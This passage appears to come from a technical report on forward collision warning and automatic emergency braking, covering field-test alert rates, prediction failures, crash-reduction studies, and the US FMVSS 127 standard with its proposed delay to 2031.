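A single overall alert rate can also hide large differences between road types. In a General Motors field test, drivers received 1.1 alerts per 100 miles overall, but six times as many per mile on surface roads (ordinary streets and roads with junctions) as on freeways. They drove about half their miles on each, so they received roughly 1.9 alerts per 100 miles on surface roads and 0.3 on freeways. At those rates, a driver who covers 90% of their miles on surface roads would receive about 1.7 alerts per 100 miles, and one who covers 90% on freeways would receive about 0.5.

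### The General Motors field test

NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test Report* (2005) describes this test. Over 12 months, 96 people in southeastern Michigan drove 137,000 miles in about ten Buick LeSabres equipped with radar-based FCW and adaptive cruise control. Each person used the Buick as a personal car for three or four weeks, with the warnings off for the first week to provide a baseline. The engineers recalibrated the system after the first 15 drivers, who are probably the ones Smith and Zhang say called it unreliable. The results here are from the 66 drivers who used the final version.

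When drivers controlled the speed themselves, they received 1.44 imminent alerts per 100 miles. The rate was 0.38 with adaptive cruise control, which drivers used more in easier traffic. Across all driving, individual drivers' rates ranged from 0.08 to 4.34 per 100 miles.

Heavy freeway traffic raised the alert rate by only 20 per cent compared with sparse traffic. One reason may be that the system switched off when the car slowed below 20 mph, so it gave no alerts in slow jams.

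The table shows what caused the alerts when drivers controlled the speed.

| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Stationary object that was never in the car's path | 36% |
| Moving vehicle that was in the car's lane for part of the approach | 32% |
| Moving vehicle that was in the car's lane throughout | 27% |
| Moving vehicle that was never in the car's path | 3% |
| Crossing vehicle | 2% |
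| Other, including a stopped vehicle in the car's lane | Under 1% |

The stationary objects included signs, mailboxes and overpasses. In the second group, the most common case was a lead vehicle turning off the road. Drivers braked after 88 per cent of alerts about a vehicle that stayed in their lane, but after only 30 per cent of alerts where a turn or lane change would normally resolve the conflict.

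Of 240 alerts about stationary objects, only one involved a stopped vehicle in the car's path. The report therefore recommended removing alerts about objects that the radar had never detected moving. In driving without cruise control, this would have cut the alert rate to about 0.9 per 100 miles. It would also have left drivers with no warning of a broken-down car that was already stationary when it came into view.

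No crashes occurred during the test, so the system's value for safety is a matter of judgement. The researchers examined 65 alerts in which the driver had looked away, seemed startled, braked hard or steered, and considered 13 of them valuable.

Many drivers complained of unnecessary alerts, and most thought the system would help other people more than themselves. Older drivers liked it best. About 45 per cent of participants said they would probably or definitely buy FCW with a new car, but most would not pay $1,000 for it. Acceptance was not significantly related to the number of alerts a driver received, which fits the earlier suggestion that the share of useful alerts matters more.

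### Alerts in 14 Teslas

In a newer study, published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded 14 owners of Tesla Model S and Model X cars over about 27,000 miles. The cars gave 1,429 forward collision warnings, or 5.3 per 100 miles. A trained annotator watched video of the road and judged how likely a crash had looked when each alert sounded.

| Judgement | Share of alerts | One alert every |
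|---|---|---|
| Crash unlikely | 66.7% | 28 miles |
| Nuisance (no relevant vehicle) | 22.2% | 85 miles |
| Crash possible but not imminent | 7.8% | 240 miles |
| Crash possible and imminent | 2.3% | 820 miles |

The researchers counted the first two groups, 89 per cent of all alerts, as false positives. Some of these may have been unneeded rather than false. In the "crash unlikely" group, drivers slowed by about 7 mph on average, starting about a second before the alert, so some drivers were probably already responding to a real conflict.

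Nuisance alerts came mostly on urban and local roads. About 63 per cent were on residential and other minor or secondary roads, and 13 per cent were on motorways and trunk roads. Of the alerts where a crash was possible, 44 per cent came on motorways and trunk roads, with an uncertainty range of 17 to 71 per cent. The average speed before the motorway alerts was 35 mph, on roads with a typical limit of 65 mph, which suggests congestion. The study doesn't give the distance driven on each type of road, so these shares can't be converted into alert rates.

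The position of other vehicles differed even more. A vehicle was in the adjacent lane in 71 per cent of the less serious alerts but only 1 per cent of the more serious ones. An oncoming vehicle was in the next lane in 12 per cent of the less serious alerts and none of the others. Errors in predicting sideways movement would produce this pattern, but so would a tracker that puts a vehicle in the wrong lane. A lead vehicle was present in about 65 per cent of alerts at every level of severity except nuisance alerts, where it was present in 17 per cent.

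Drivers slowed by about 14 mph and braked at up to 0.4 g when a crash was possible, compared with 4 mph and 0.1 g after nuisance alerts. In the four seconds after a less serious alert, they looked inside the car more often, perhaps to find out what the alert meant. A false alarm can therefore draw a driver's eyes away from the road.

The sample is small and unusual, with 13 men and one woman, all driving Teslas. Alerts per driver averaged 99 with a standard deviation of 113, so the average among similar owners over the same distance could plausibly be from about 35 to 165. The severity ratings depend on human judgement, and Tesla has changed its software since the recordings. Because the researchers started from the alerts, they could not count dangers that triggered no alert.

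The Teslas gave almost four times as many alerts per mile as the Buicks did without cruise control. The roads, drivers and warning thresholds all differed, so this doesn't mean that warnings have become worse. The large field studies published in 2025 measured crashes instead of alerts, so they don't provide a newer alert rate.

### Situations that defeat prediction

The table lists common situations in which a reasonable forecast turns out to be wrong. The first three are typical of highways and the others of cities.

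| Situation | Wrong prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | It will stay in its lane | Late alert |
| Lead vehicle swerves around a stopped car | The lane beyond the lead vehicle is clear | Late or missed alert |
| Stop-and-go wave | The lead vehicle will brake to a stop | False alarm |
| Lead vehicle turns off | It will stay in the lane | False alarm |
| Vehicle crosses at a junction | It will give way | Late or missed alert |
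| Parked car on a curve | The ego vehicle will go straight on | False alarm |
| Pedestrian hidden by a van | Nobody is there | Late or missed alert |
| Pedestrian at the kerb stops | The pedestrian will walk into the road | False alarm |

Most of these errors have an opposite, such as a false alarm about a cut-in that never comes.

If a car leaves a slow exit queue and enters the ego vehicle's lane 12 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second slower, contact would follow in 1.2 seconds. The driver in the earlier examples needs 2.2 seconds at this closing speed, so the alert has to sound one second before the other car reaches the lane line. In a 3.5-metre lane, the side of a centred car is about 0.85 metres from the line, a distance it covers in 0.85 seconds at a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. The alert is therefore due before the car starts to move sideways, and the predictor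 would have to use clues such as an indicator light or a difference in speed between the lanes.

A lead vehicle that swerves around a stopped car poses a different problem, because the stopped car's motion is easy to predict once the sensors detect it. Suppose the ego vehicle follows one second behind at 25 metres per second, and the lead driver swerves 1.5 seconds before hitting the stopped car. The stopped car is then 2.7 seconds from the ego vehicle, allowing for the length of the lead vehicle. The driver needs 3.7 seconds to stop, so even an immediate alert leads to an impact at about 16 metres per second (57 km/h). Following one second further back would make up the shortfall, but a better trajectory predictor would not. If the system ignores objects it has never detected moving, as the 2005 report recommended, it gives no alert.

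Stop-and-go waves make it hard to tell a brief slowdown from a full stop. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres apart, when the lead car brakes at 2 metres per second squared for 2.5 seconds and then regains its speed at the same rate. If the following driver does nothing, the gap shrinks to a minimum of 7.5 metres, so any alert is a false alarm. A system that alerts when the predicted time to collision (TTC) falls below 2.5 seconds would do so after 2.0 seconds of braking if it used a constant-acceleration predictor. With a constant-velocity predictor it would not alert, because the lowest predicted TTC is 2.75 seconds.

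If the lead vehicle keeps braking instead, the same constant-acceleration predictor gives 2.5 seconds of warning, while a constant-velocity predictor gives only 1.85 seconds. The lead vehicle moves identically in both cases until after the first alert is due. A learned predictor could distinguish the two cases if it detected the cars further ahead speeding up again, but in dense traffic the lead vehicle often blocks the view. Closing speeds are also low there, which makes the predicted time to collision more sensitive to small errors.

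At city junctions, reliable warnings depend heavily on predicting what drivers will decide. A predictor may correctly expect the lead vehicle to turn off, but if that vehicle stops for a pedestrian with its rear still in the lane, the alert comes late. The predictor must also time crossing traffic precisely. A car 4.5 metres long, crossing at 10 metres per second, blocks the path of a 1.8-metre-wide ego vehicle for only 0.63 seconds. An error of 3 metres along the car's path shifts its predicted arrival by 0.3 seconds, which can turn a predicted collision into a predicted near miss. Wrongly predicting whether the car will stop at the line reduces reliability even more.

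For a parked car on a curve, the error is in the predicted path of the ego vehicle itself. On a street that bends with a radius of 60 metres, a straight predicted path is off by about 5 metres after 25 metres, or 2.5 seconds at 10 metres per second. A car parked on the outside of the bend appears to be in the ego vehicle's path until the driver starts to steer.

Hidden pedestrians leave too little time for any predictor that must detect them first. Suppose someone walks out from behind a van at 1.5 metres per second, 1 metre from the edge of the ego vehicle's path. The pedestrian enters the path after 0.7 seconds and leaves it after 1.9 seconds. A driver travelling at 10 metres per second needs 2.2 seconds to stop.

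A visible pedestrian can also change course within a step or two. If the system assumes that everyone walking towards the kerb will continue into the road, it gives many false alarms. If it waits for the first step off the kerb, it has too little time to warn the driver, as with the van.

### What crash records show

Researchers test whether these systems prevent crashes by comparing the crash records of cars with and without them. Cicchino's *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning Systems with and without Autonomous Emergency Braking* used police-reported crashes from 27 US states between 2010 and 2014 to compare crash rates per insured vehicle year between cars with an optional system and the same models without it. The study controlled for other factors affecting crash risk, but buyers who pay extra for safety equipment may still be more careful drivers.

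Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* reports the first results, which were 23 per cent fewer rear-end crashes with FCW alone and 39 per cent fewer with FCW and automatic emergency braking (AEB). Rear-end crashes with injuries fell by 42 per cent with both systems but by only 6 per cent with FCW alone, which was not statistically significant. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* later put the reduction in all rear-end crashes with AEB at about half.

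The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, uses a method that doesn't need mileage. It assumes that front crash prevention in a car has no effect on how often other cars hit it from behind. Those crashes therefore indicate how much the car is exposed to traffic:

reduction = 1 − (striking / struck, with AEB) / (striking / struck, without AEB)

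PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) counted 115,248 striking and 364,432 struck cars with AEB, and 467,649 striking and 618,350 struck cars without it. The ratio of striking to struck cars was 0.32 with AEB and 0.76 without it, a raw reduction of 58 per cent. Adjusting for drivers, conditions, vehicles and model years lowered the estimate to 49 per cent, so other differences between the two groups accounted for part of the raw reduction.

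The estimate for FCW alone comes from the partnership's first study, *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues. They linked equipment data for 47 million vehicles to crash reports from 13 states.

| Study | Crash years | FCW alone | FCW with AEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, first results | 2010–2014 | 23% | 39% |
| Aukema and colleagues | 2016–2021 | 16% | 49% |
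| PARTS, January 2025 | 2016–2023 | No estimate | 49% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 16 per cent figure is 13 to 20 per cent. The figure may never be updated for newer cars, because too few of them have FCW without AEB. According to PARTS's *Market Penetration Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024), the share of vehicles with FCW rose from 12.8 per cent in model year 2015 to 94 per cent in 2023, as carmakers merged warnings into braking systems. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that by December 2026, 20 manufacturers had met a pledge to put AEB on nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

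The gap between 16 and 49 per cent may arise partly because AEB doesn't depend on the driver's reaction, and partly because it can wait until shortly before impact, when prediction is easier. Crash records can't separate these two effects. Cars with FCW alone may also have had simpler sensors.

PARTS found that AEB reduced rear-end crashes less at intersections, on curves, on roads with lower speed limits, in the dark and in wet weather. The reduction was also smaller when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or heavy truck. IIHS's *Autobrake is good, but it could be better* lists turning and lane-change crashes among those where braking systems need to improve. These are broadly the situations in which trajectories are hard to predict, but missed detections or slippery roads could also explain the smaller reductions. PARTS also had no data on whether drivers had switched AEB off.

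Pedestrian systems prevent a much smaller share of crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by 8.5 per cent (interval 3.6 to 13.2 per cent). Sudden changes of course and pedestrians hidden from view may partly explain the smaller reduction. The estimate is also less certain because how often a car is hit from behind is probably a poor measure of how often it meets pedestrians.

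Automatic emergency braking was associated with a 45.5 per cent reduction in rear-end crashes for model years 2015 to 2017 and a 51.6 per cent reduction for 2021 to 2023. Better prediction could have contributed to the improvement, but so could better sensors, braking or calibration.

### How mostly unnecessary alerts can prevent crashes

A system can prevent crashes even if most of its alerts are unnecessary. The MIT study's figure of 89 per cent unnecessary alerts is consistent with the 16 per cent reduction in crashes for FCW alone, because the two percentages measure different things.

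At the Tesla rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year receives about 635 alerts a year. If that driver would otherwise have one rear-end crash in 25 years, the estimate that Smith and Zhang cite, and warnings prevent 16 per cent of such crashes, the system prevents one crash in about 156 years of driving, after roughly 99,000 alerts. Warnings can therefore reduce rear-end crashes by about a sixth even if only one alert in 100,000 prevents a crash. These are rough estimates because the figures come from different cars and periods.

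This works only if drivers still respond to the rare alert about a real conflict. The field data are fairly encouraging, because drivers in both studies braked much more after these alerts than after others. They seem to treat an alert as a reason to check the road rather than an order to brake, so most false alarms probably do little harm. However, many drivers in the MIT study were already looking at the road more before the alert, so the danger may have caused much of their braking.

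A warning system may also prevent crashes by changing how people drive between alerts. In the General Motors test, drivers spent 30 per cent of their following time less than one second behind the car ahead without the system, and 25.5 per cent with it. The imminent alerts may not have caused the change, because the system also displayed visual cautions about short headways and drivers had adaptive cruise control for part of the time. A later US field test that Zhu and colleagues review found a rise instead, from 13 to 16 per cent. In their own study, drivers with FCW reacted faster in ordinary car-following when the difference in speed was large. The General Motors test found no change in how often drivers closed in on other vehicles or how severe those conflicts became, so any benefit there probably came from longer following distances or from the few alerts that reached a distracted driver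 in time.

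## What regulators test and what counts as a defect

Regulators mostly judge a collision warning on a test track, before the car goes on sale. They deal with false alarms later, if drivers complain.

In the United States, the main rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). Congress ordered such a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires both FCW and AEB on new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds built on or after 1 September 2029.

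### What the standard requires

The warning must work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a lead vehicle, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The standard requires a sound that pulses 6 to 12 times a second, at a pitch of at least 800 hertz and 15 to 30 decibels above the cabin noise. A steady red symbol must also light up near the driver's line of sight.

NHTSA can choose any values within the ranges below for its lead-vehicle tests.

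| Lead vehicle | Ego vehicle's speed, no manual braking | Ego vehicle's speed, with manual braking | Gap at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h | 5 s before impact |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h | 5 s before impact |
| Braking at 0.3–0.5 g from the ego vehicle's speed | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h | 12–40 m |

At a test speed of 100 km/h, five seconds from a stopped vehicle is a gap of 139 metres. The gaps in the braking test are consistent with those in Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety.

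A car passes if, in every run, it gives a warning, then brakes automatically and does not touch the target. If adaptive cruise control is on, the car may skip the warning but must still brake.

In the runs with manual braking, a robot starts to press the pedal one second after the alert, just hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. From 100 km/h, that braking alone would avoid hitting a stopped vehicle only if the alert came at least 4.5 seconds before the projected impact. If the alert comes later, AEB has to add braking force. The robot also reacts faster than the distracted drivers in the track experiment by Forkenbrock and colleagues, who took 1.52 seconds on average to brake after an audible alert.

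No test goes above 100 km/h, although the warning has to work at up to 145 km/h. Carmakers certify their own systems for speeds between the two. A driver who approaches a stationary queue at 145 km/h, reacts in 1.2 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 5.2 seconds of warning, or 210 metres.

### No minimum warning time

The standard doesn't set a minimum lead time for the warning. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a reply by NHTSA to petitions from carmakers, explains that the tests have no criterion for when the alert sounds, except that it should not come after the automatic braking. Carmakers decide the timing, as long as their choice is "not clearly erroneous". The standard requires automatic braking when a collision is "imminent", but NHTSA declined to define that word.

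A warning can therefore meet the standard and still come too late to help the driver. Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 80 km/h and can brake at 9 metres per second squared. AEB can start braking as late as about 1.2 seconds before impact and still avoid contact. An alert just before that braking would satisfy the standard, but at this speed the driver in the example above would need it 3.4 seconds before impact.

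Requiring an early alert would force systems to act on longer and less accurate forecasts, which is one reason to leave the timing open. The timing also matters less when automatic emergency braking (AEB) will prevent the crash anyway, but an early warning could still help at 130 km/h or on a wet road, where AEB may not prevent it.

Under a voluntary 2016 agreement to fit AEB to nearly all new vehicles, carmakers had to attest that their warnings met some of NHTSA's timing requirements, according to IIHS. The agreement's braking standard was much weaker. One way to meet it was to slow the car by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph.

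### How much prediction the tests involve

The test with a braking lead vehicle checks one simple prediction, that the lead vehicle will keep braking. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, when the lead vehicle starts to brake at 0.5 g. If the ego vehicle can brake at 9 m/s², it has to start within about 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision. At the 1.5-second mark, the required deceleration is 9 m/s² if the lead vehicle keeps braking, but only 4.1 m/s² if it holds its current speed. A system that assumes constant velocity could therefore underestimate the braking needed and brake too late.

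A constant-acceleration model is enough to avoid this mistake. In every run the lead vehicle brakes to a stop, so a system that predicts every braking car will stop is always correct. In stop-and-go traffic, the same assumption causes false alarms. A learned predictor that could tell a brief slowdown from a full stop would have no advantage in this test.

The test surroundings are also much simpler than those in real traffic. NHTSA runs the lead-vehicle tests in daylight on a dry, uniform surface, with no rain or fog. Any lane markings are straight. The car may not pass under a bridge or an overhead sign, and no other vehicle or stationary object may be within 7.4 metres of either side of its path, a distance that covers the whole next lane. The tests therefore leave out the roadside objects and next-lane vehicles that were present during many of the unnecessary alerts in the General Motors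 and MIT studies. They also leave out cut-ins and lead vehicles that turn off.

The pedestrian tests are somewhat more varied, with adults who cross, stand still or walk along the road, sometimes in the dark. In the hardest one, a child-sized mannequin walks out at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars. It may come into view only about 1.6 seconds before it reaches the middle of the car's path. At the top test speed of 50 km/h, the driver in the earlier example needs 2.6 seconds, so only automatic braking can prevent contact.

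In the crossing tests, every mannequin keeps walking until the run ends, whereas real pedestrians often stop at the kerb. A system that assumes everyone near the kerb will step into the road would therefore do well in these tests but give many false alarms on a shopping street.

### Two tests for false braking and none for false warnings

FMVSS 127 has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, the car drives between two cars parked 4.5 metres apart. NHTSA runs both tests with and without manual braking.

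The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration to what the driver's braking produces. Milder false braking is allowed, and at just under 0.25 g it would slow the car by almost 9 km/h in one second.

False warnings don't count against a car. Under the test procedure, if an alert sounds, the driver releases the accelerator and the run continues. A car that sounded an alert at every steel plate and every pair of parked cars could still comply.

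Neither test involves predicting what another driver will do. The steel plate mainly tests whether the system recognises a flat object that reflects radar. The parked cars test whether it can locate two stationary objects and predict its own straight path between them. A car 1.8 metres wide has about 1.35 metres to spare on each side, slightly less than the 1.7 metres between cars in the earlier next-lane example.

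A few test runs also can't show that a system's false-alarm rate is low. A system that braked wrongly in one of every 100 such gaps would have a 90 per cent chance of passing ten runs in a row. On a street with parked cars on both sides, the same system could brake for no reason several times a day.

NHTSA acknowledges that the two tests are not comprehensive. It chose them because it believes they represent the most common situations and address known engineering problems.

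The standard also limits what drivers can do about false alarms. With a few exceptions, such as for police cars and towing, carmakers may not provide a control that makes the system stop meeting the requirements. The warning is one of those requirements, so this appears to rule out a switch that turns it off. Drivers may still be able to choose an earlier or later warning, but the car has to meet the requirements in every setting. Drivers who can't turn off an unreliable warning may learn to ignore it.

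### The carmakers' case against the 2024 rule

In June 2024, Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. They mainly objected to the ban on any contact with the target. They argued that to avoid contact at high speeds, a car must predict a collision and brake earlier, and that predicting earlier causes more unnecessary braking. A car behind could then hit the one that braked.

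Toyota argued that engineers can improve how a system handles curves and parked cars, but can't design one to predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may change course to avoid a collision.

The basic argument is sound. With braking at 9 metres per second squared, AEB has to start 0.6 seconds before impact at 40 km/h and 1.2 seconds before at 80 km/h. If the spread of the sideways error grows by 0.4 metres per second of forecast, as assumed earlier, a 0.6-second forecast would almost never wrongly put a car from the next lane in the ego vehicle's path. A 1.2-second forecast would do so about once in 3,400 passes. Toyota's claim about intentions is too absolute, though, because learned predictors can pick up some signs of intentions from surrounding traffic.

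The remedy Toyota and Volkswagen proposed, that NHTSA allow contact at up to 10 km/h, is less convincing. In the 80 km/h example, a car that starts braking 0.02 seconds too late hits the target at 10 km/h, so allowing that contact would let AEB wait only that much longer and would hardly reduce false braking.

Variation between runs is a bigger problem for carmakers. The Alliance pointed out that in NHTSA's research on three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time to collision at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If the variation is as large at 80 km/h, a car that brakes 0.15 seconds late hits the target at 28 km/h. To pass every run, a carmaker would have to set the system to brake earlier than it usually needs to, which would cause some extra false braking. The petitioners asked NHTSA to let a car pass on, for example, five runs out of seven. The agency refused, partly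 because a robot presses the brake pedal in these tests, so a human driver's technique does not affect the result.

In November 2024, NHTSA rejected the main false-alarm argument as largely speculative because the petitioners had no data on how often false braking would occur under the new rule. NHTSA had no such data either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same as in current cars. The agency argued that extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to change the result, since it estimated the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs. It also expected the spread of AEB to limit the harm, presumably because the car behind would often brake automatically too.

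NHTSA had better evidence that the tests were achievable. In its 2023 research, one car avoided contact in every scenario but one. With a braking lead vehicle, it hit the target in three of five runs, at about 5 km/h or less. That car cost less than the market average. The agency also cited IIHS tests in which vehicles approached a stationary target at 70 km/h. The share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run rose from 10 per cent for model year 2023 to 56 per cent for 2024.

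In January 2025, the Alliance challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that the case had been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule. They quote the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, as saying the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

### The proposal to wait until 2031

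On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the change were final, but the 2029 deadline stays in force until NHTSA finalizes the change.

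NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency said preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles showed that current systems still have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in poor light. In 2024, by contrast, NHTSA cited rapid improvement in test results to defend the original deadline.

The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and add procedures to check whether a car detects faults in its own system. None of the announced changes would add a minimum warning time or a limit on false warnings.

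NHTSA is now asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, with 60 days for comments. Two years earlier, it rejected the carmakers' argument mainly because such data was lacking. Carmakers can best supply the data, since many of their cars can record when the brakes came on and what the sensors detected. They also have an interest in the outcome, so raw counts per mile on stated types of road would be more useful than a selection of incidents.

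Safety groups oppose the delay. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and safety groups and insurers, calls it unnecessary in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (Chase, 2026). She points out that 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of AEB. She also says the decision is hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to introduce automated vehicles faster, since those vehicles depend on automatic braking.

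A car can have AEB and still fail a no-contact test at 80 km/h, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't show whether carmakers can meet the deadline. But delay would postpone a standard that, according to Harris and colleagues, NHTSA expected to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. Cars built in the two extra years could also stay on the road for well over a decade without meeting the standard.

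### False activations after sale

Once a car is on the road, US law requires its manufacturer to remedy any unreasonable safety risk, even if the car passed every test. NHTSA can open an investigation, or the manufacturer can start a recall itself. NHTSA prefers to handle false activations this way because they vary too much for a fixed set of tests to cover. The Alliance considers this unfair, since a carmaker might have to recall cars for a side effect of meeting the standard. NHTSA replied that good intentions do not excuse a manufacturer.

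NHTSA has not set a rate of false activations per mile above which a system counts as defective. Investigators instead look at the danger an activation creates, which depends mainly on how hard and how long the car brakes. If a car brakes unnecessarily at 3 metres per second squared for one second, the car behind gets 1.5 metres closer during that second, then another 3 metres closer each second until one of the drivers responds. If the car in front brakes at 9 metres per second squared for 1.5 seconds, the car behind gets about 10 metres closer during the braking and is then closing at 13.5 metres per second.

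By this standard, a false warning is rarely dangerous on its own because it doesn't slow the car. But it can be part of a recall, as in 2021, when Tesla recalled cars after a software update caused both false collision warnings and unexpected automatic braking.

NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in 2022 into unexpected deceleration in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It closed the inquiry on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard and a large drop in incidents. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency had about 300 reports when the inquiry opened. It received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem.

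The agency also found that the cars kept their lane position and that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. It therefore based its decision on the consequences of the braking as well as on how often drivers reported it.

The updates probably explain part of the drop, but complaint counts are a poor measure of how often a system is wrong. The 19 reports in 2025 amount to one for every 37,000 cars. The 14 Teslas in the MIT study gave more than 300 nuisance warnings in about 27,000 miles. The two figures are not directly comparable, because warnings are far more common than unexpected braking, but few drivers would report a nuisance warning to a regulator. Reports can also fall because owners get used to a fault or because news coverage fades.

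Drivers in Europe have made similar complaints. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, reports that eleven drivers have filed a legal complaint alleging that their cars' automatic braking stopped them suddenly and without warning. One said this happened while driving at 100 km/h on a motorway. The French Transport Ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults. If the sensors detected objects that were not there, a better trajectory predictor would not have prevented the braking.
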